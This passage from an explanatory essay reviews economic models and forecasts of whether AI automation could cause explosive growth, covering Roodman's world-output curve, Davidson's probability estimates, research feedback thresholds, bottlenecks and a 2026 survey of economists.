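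Research might also depend on experiments that have to be done in sequence, which would set a maximum rate of progress however many researchers worked in parallel. Bloom and colleagues' estimate can't rule this out, because it gives only the ratio of λ to β, and both could be close to zero. Faster computers might raise the maximum over time, but nobody knows by how much.

The third objection is that rapid invention destroys the profits that pay for it. In an appendix, Aghion and colleagues model innovation in two stages and assume machines can speed up only the first. Investors then put less into the human stage, and growth can fall. Automating both stages wouldn't necessarily help. In many models of this kind, capital is already the only input to research, and growth still doesn't explode because nobody funds an invention that will immediately become obsolete. But this limit applies to research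 for profit, and governments and universities could continue unprofitable research.

A technical or commercial limit on the speed of research rules out a Type II explosion through this loop but allows a Type I explosion, which needs only full automation of production and a steadily rising A.

### Feedback between research sectors

The condition above treats technology as a single stock. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) divide research into sectors, where progress in one speeds up research in the others. Better software and better chips both increase the number of AI workers, and those workers do research in every sector. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers, they report that growth becomes explosive if AI can do 13% of the tasks in every sector.

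A rough calculation with the ratios above shows why the threshold is so low. Suppose that AI does a fraction f of tasks everywhere and the effective number of AI workers rises by 1%. Chip research, with a ratio of five, eventually raises the quality of chips by 5f%. Software, with a ratio of one, improves by f%. The rest of the economy produces about 1.3f% more, which pays for about 1.3f% more chips. Together these effects raise the effective number of AI workers by a further 7.3f%, which exceeds the original 1% if f is above about 14%.

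Most of that total comes from chip research. If chips had the same ratio as software, the threshold would be about 30%. On its own, software research has a ratio close to the threshold. This is consistent with Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, which gives odds of about 50% that software feedback alone can sustain accelerating progress. In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite output within six years.

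The 13% threshold and the six-year simulation assume there are no weak links. Davidson and colleagues combine tasks in a Cobb-Douglas function, so output can grow without limit even if people's tasks never improve. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, as in the work of Jones and Tonetti, each addition to the AI workforce has less effect than the one before, and the feedback weakens. Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still explode in this case if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, but a one-time automation of 13% would not be enough. Even without weak links, an economy just above the threshold could take many decades to explode, and they describe their result as "a statement about possibility".

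### Growth tied to computing power

Full automation doesn't lead to an explosion in every model. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work, given enough computing power. As computing power grows, firms automate all the work that growth depends on, and output becomes

Y = A(Q + H)

Here Q is the available computing power and H is the amount needed to replicate what people do. This is the AK model with computing power as the capital, plus a contribution from labour that stops growing. People may keep some work that growth doesn't depend on, such as crafts or hospitality, but nobody earns more than it would cost to replace them with computers, and labour's share of income goes to zero.

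Restrepo finds that when AI also does scientific research, output grows 1 + 1/β times as fast as computing power. If β is 3 and computing power grows by 10% a year, output grows by 13.3% a year. This is faster than without automated science, but the growth rate is still constant.

It stays constant because Restrepo assumes that computing power grows at a fixed rate, whatever happens to output. If people instead invested a constant share of output in computers, better technology would raise output and therefore investment in computing power, which would improve technology faster. His model would then become the case with α equal to one, and growth would become explosive. The disagreement with Trammell and Korinek is therefore about whether investment can keep increasing the supply of computers or something else limits it.

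Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, comment on Restrepo's paper and urge economists to model the supply of computing power explicitly. They doubt that its past growth will continue. The yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, although graphics chips kept improving for longer. If chip research is finding gains harder to achieve, that also weakens the feedback behind Davidson and colleagues' low threshold. Thompson and colleagues add that scarce minerals could break the assumption of constant returns, and that some work, such as professional sport, has value because people do it. They note that such work need not stop growth, provided the rest of the economy can expand without it.

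Trammell and Korinek are also less confident than Restrepo that workers would gain. Restrepo shows that total wages can't end up below their level in an economy without AI or computers, because workers could withdraw and produce as they did before. But workers today already benefit from partial automation, so that level could be lower than what they earn now. The argument also fails if the workers who withdrew had to compete with the AI economy for land or energy.

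Part of their case for a slow transition is out of date. As evidence that some tasks would need enormous computing power, they cited a best AI score of 16% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, against a human average of 62%. Later models have scored well above 16%. For their separate point about cost, they cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision could already perform, in which employing people remained worthwhile for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

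## Open Philanthropy's reports on explosive growth and the data

Trammell and Korinek's models give conditions for explosive growth but no probability or date. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, wanted estimates of both to help decide how much to spend on risks from advanced AI. One of its researchers studied the long record of world output, and another combined that record with growth theory.

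### World output since 10,000 BCE

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) fitted a curve to estimates of gross world product over 12,000 years. The estimates start at $1.6 billion a year, which is four million people living on $400 each, and end at about $74 trillion in 2019. Growth first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900.

No curve with a constant growth rate fits this record, so Roodman used one in which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. He included random shocks to represent events like the Black Death. Extended into the future, the curve gives a Type II explosion. The median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

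To illustrate the acceleration, Roodman describes an economy whose output is its ordinary inputs (workers, machines and skills) multiplied by its technology. In each generation, people add to both stocks an amount equal to current output:

| Generation | Ordinary inputs | Technology | Output | Rise in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4-fold |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 36 | 9-fold |
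| 3 | 42 | 42 | 1,764 | 49-fold |

If the level of technology stayed at one, inputs and output would double each generation, as in an AK model with A equal to one. Growth accelerates here because investment raises A as well as K.

Roodman doesn't treat 2047 as a forecast. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They apparently meant the date as a joke. Population growth has slowed sharply since the late 1960s. Robert Solow objected to such models because they imply that a quantity will exceed "any stated bound before Christmas", which is a stronger claim than that it will eventually exceed any bound.

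Roodman responds that an infinite result shows where a model stops being accurate. For example, new technologies take time to spread, which would keep output finite but could still leave it enormous. When he adds natural resources that production uses up, output shoots up and then collapses. He therefore reads the curve as "a sign of instability in the human trajectory" and considers AI the most plausible cause of another economic explosion.

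### Why AI workers might restart the acceleration

Growth in the richest countries stopped accelerating long ago. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, attributes both the acceleration and its end to how people used extra output. For most of history, better farming produced more food, which supported more people, who had more ideas. Labour was therefore accumulable. Around 1880, families in richer societies began to have fewer children as incomes rose, so extra output made people richer instead of more numerous. This ended the feedback loop. Davidson argues that AI workers would restore it, because investment can increase their number.

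He describes AI first as labour and then as capital, and both descriptions lead to the AK model. The first can be illustrated with a Cobb-Douglas function that combines equipment and workers, with α equal to one third and A equal to one. If an AI worker costs the same as a unit of equipment, output is highest when a third of the total stock is equipment and two thirds is AI workers. Once human workers are a negligible part of the workforce, output is about 0.53 times the total stock. Doubling the stock doubles output, so this is Y = AK with A equal to 0.53.

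Extra laptops eventually add nothing to output because nobody is free to use them. But if AI is a form of capital that replaces both the laptop and its user, output can rise in proportion to capital. Davidson writes the fully automated economy as Y = AK.

Research makes growth accelerate. Trammell and Korinek's condition for a Type II explosion is that λ/β exceeds the share of income earned by inputs people can't accumulate. This condition fits all three periods. It fails today because λ/β is about one third, while labour alone earns about two thirds of income. It held before 1880 if land earned a quarter of income and λ/β was also about one third. It would hold again with AI workers.

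### Davidson's probabilities

In the main text of his 2021 report, Davidson gives a probability of over 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time to cause explosive growth this century. He gives over one third that explosive growth then follows, and so over 10% overall. An appendix gives a higher estimate of about 30%, which he builds up in steps:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2080, AI can do any job that people can do remotely | 45% |
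| Such AI tends to cause explosive growth | 80% |
| No unexpected bottleneck prevents it | 75% |
| All three | 27% |

Adding a small chance of explosive growth without such AI brings the total to about 28%, which Davidson rounds to 30%. He says that on another day he might have said 15% or 60%. The outcome he considers most likely, at about 40%, is that output per person grows by less than 1.5% a year, because he thinks modern growth has depended on a growing number of researchers, and population growth is slowing.

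These judgements predate ChatGPT, and later progress in AI affects the 45% most directly. Raising it to 90% would double the total to 54%. The other two steps give a 60% chance of explosive growth once the AI exists, and faster progress in AI is little evidence for or against that figure. Davidson's 2026 work with Halperin and others is more relevant to the 60%, since it finds that partial automation could be enough if there are no weak links.

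Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put the chance at about even if AI can do most or all tasks, and consider anything below 20% unreasonably low. (They describe Davidson's 30% as conditional on advanced AI, but his conditional figure is the 60%.)

### How well history supports the loop

The ancient data are poor. Most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, so early output figures are largely estimates of population. According to Davidson, Ben Garfinkel has proposed that growth rose in a single slow step between 1500 and 1900. Davidson accepts that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600, which would remove much of the evidence for a feedback loop operating over millennia.

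In reply, he points out that Roodman moved all the data points to the tops and bottoms of their uncertainty ranges, and the median date of explosive growth changed by less than five years. This shows that errors in the data hardly affect the forecast if one accepts the shape of the curve, which the test doesn't check. The forecast also depends on how far back the data go. Roodman's model still puts the probability of explosive growth by 2100 above 50% when it uses data from 1300 onwards, but not when it uses data from 1600 onwards.

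Roodman's own test favours a break around the industrial revolution. He fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated the following 120 years many times. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. When he repeated the test for 1870 and 1913, output was again above the 90th percentile, while the four results since 1990 were all low. If the model were correct, the percentiles would be scattered evenly.

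The recent slowdown also makes 2047 implausible, because the model's median growth rate for 2020 is about 7%. Davidson built a version that starts from actual growth and samples from past changes in the growth rate. Historically, the growth rate has risen by about 40% each time world output doubled. From 3% a year, it would pass 30% after seven doublings, or about 76 years. This version gives a median date of 2093 and a 15% chance that explosive growth never comes.

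A past step change in growth doesn't rule out another. Robin Hanson models history as a series of such steps and tentatively predicts another by 2100, after which output would double every two weeks or less. But two or three steps are far too few to establish a pattern, as Davidson also cautions.

Societies that couldn't share ideas would provide better evidence for the loop. Michael Kremer (1993) compared five regions that had been separate since about 10,000 BCE: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. Their ranking by technology in 1500 matched their ranking by initial population, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. But Eurasia also had more plants and animals suitable for farming, which could explain its lead without any effect of population on ideas.

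The argument that full automation brings explosive growth depends less on the historical data than Roodman's curve suggests. Constant returns to machines that need no workers would give AK growth regardless of how the economy grew in the past. The data matter for the further claim that more minds produce enough new ideas to make growth accelerate. If Davidson is right that the feedback loop broke in 1880, the curve also can't predict when growth will next accelerate, because that requires AI.

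### Early signs in economic data

William Nordhaus tested whether information technology was leading the American economy towards explosive growth. One test was whether capital's share of income was rising quickly, since that share approaches 100% in an AK economy. According to Davidson, five of the seven tests counted against an approaching explosion, and the other two showed movement so slow that explosive growth would arrive around 2100. Trammell and Korinek report that updating the tests to 2025 gives similar results.

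Davidson lowered his estimate for explosive growth before 2040 because of these tests, but barely changed it for 2050 to 2100. Nordhaus's data ended around 2014, and a small sector can grow quickly for years before it affects the total. Suppose that AI accounts for 1% of output and grows by 40% a year, while everything else grows by 2%:

| Year | AI's share of output | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|
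| 0 | 1% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 5% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 19% | 9.3% |
| 15 | 54% | 22.5% |

National statistics would show little for the first five years. However, the table assumes that AI's share of income won't fall as AI gets cheaper, even though computers' share fell as they got cheaper.

The latest American figures look ordinary. Output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It rose at an annual rate of 3.6% during the quarter, while labour costs per unit of output fell at a rate of 0.7%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Labour's share of income is labour cost per unit divided by price, so it fell during the quarter unless prices fell at least as fast. A fall is what one would expect if machines were replacing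 workers, but labour's share moves from quarter to quarter for many other reasons.

These figures are good evidence that explosive growth hasn't begun but weak evidence about whether it will, because an economy in the first row of the table would produce similar figures. They also can't show how output would respond to investment if machines needed no workers.

### Limits on speed

Full automation might raise growth without raising it to 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate what that speed would require in a model with constant returns and no technical progress. Investment in their model buys both equipment and AI workers, so it is another version of AK. Growth exceeds 30% if the cost of an AI worker is below

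$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output invested. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, they calculate, a worker would cost about $15,000 in chips and electricity at 2023 prices. An investment share of 20% would then be enough, which is roughly normal for a rich country.

The result is sensitive to the assumed cost of an AI worker. If the brain does ten times as much computation as Erdil and Besiroglu assume, the worker costs $150,000 instead of $15,000, and people would have to invest everything they produce. The $15,000 also leaves out robots. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial robots at about $100,000 each, and if every AI worker needed one, the required investment share would rise to 83%. The price of chips for a given performance has halved about every two and a half years, which would help with the first problem, but robots would have to become cheaper too.

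Davidson lists other things that could limit growth, including regulation, physical experiments, the mining and transport of materials, and the time people need to adjust. He argues that the incentives to remove such obstacles would be huge, and that it would be enough for one country to remove them. China's economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, and some companies grow by 30% a year.

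Neither precedent closely matches the world economy. China could copy technology that already existed, as Davidson acknowledges. A company that grows by 30% can hire people and buy materials from the rest of the economy, but the world has to produce everything it uses. Davidson had done very little research on bottlenecks when he gave them a 25% chance of preventing explosive growth, so that estimate deserves less weight than the others.

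On regulation, Erdil and Besiroglu cite Britain's attempts to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving the country between the 1780s and the 1840s. Smugglers got both out, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. Large AI training runs are easier to find than smuggled machinery because they need enormous numbers of chips. But better software keeps reducing the computing power that a given ability requires, so enforcement would have to become steadily more intrusive.

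Slow automation is a more serious possibility. If full automation eventually raises output 10,000-fold and the rise is spread evenly, growth is only 12% a year over 80 years, but 30% over 35 years. Erdil and Besiroglu think 30 to 40 years is the slowest plausible transition, which puts their slowest case at the threshold for explosive growth. They add that the gains would be uneven, since automating the last tasks holding back production raises output most.

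Unreliable AI could keep some of those links in place. If companies can't trust AI systems to do what they want, people will have to supervise them. Suppose people must keep a quarter of all tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one third. Unlimited output in the other tasks would then raise total output eightfold. For growth to average 30% a year, that rise would have to happen within about eight years.

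Erdil and Besiroglu judge each of nine objections either "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth. But if the five "unlikely" objections each have a 15% chance of preventing it, the four "very unlikely" ones each have a 5% chance, and all are independent, the chance that none of them prevents it is only 36%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections aren't independent, since very capable AI would help to overcome all of them, and that this makes explosive growth more likely.

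### What economists expect

Most economists expect much less. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked for forecasts of the American economy in general and under three scenarios for AI progress. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. (Open Philanthropy funded this survey and supported Erdil and Besiroglu's review.)

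The median economist expects growth of 2.5% a year around both 2030 and 2050. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, at no greater cost and with equal reliability. Even then, the median forecast for growth around 2050 is 3.5%. When Karger and colleagues pool the economists' probabilities for this scenario, they find only a 10% chance of growth above 8.4%.

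The economists' most common reason is that new technologies spread slowly. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to affect productivity. The economists also mention an ageing population and shortages of energy, chips and data centres, and some think mass unemployment or unrest could reduce growth.

The survey doesn't test the AK model's prediction, because the rapid scenario isn't full automation. The scenario describes what AI can do and leaves respondents to judge how widely companies would use it. AI surpasses people at "most" tasks in the scenario, so the remaining tasks could still be weak links. The economists also expect 55% of adults to still be working or looking for work in 2050.

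However, the survey conflicts with Davidson's 60% estimate. He assumes AI that can do any remote job, which is no stronger an assumption than the rapid scenario. He forecast world output up to 2100, while the economists forecast American output around 2050, but the later date explains only part of the gap. Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive.
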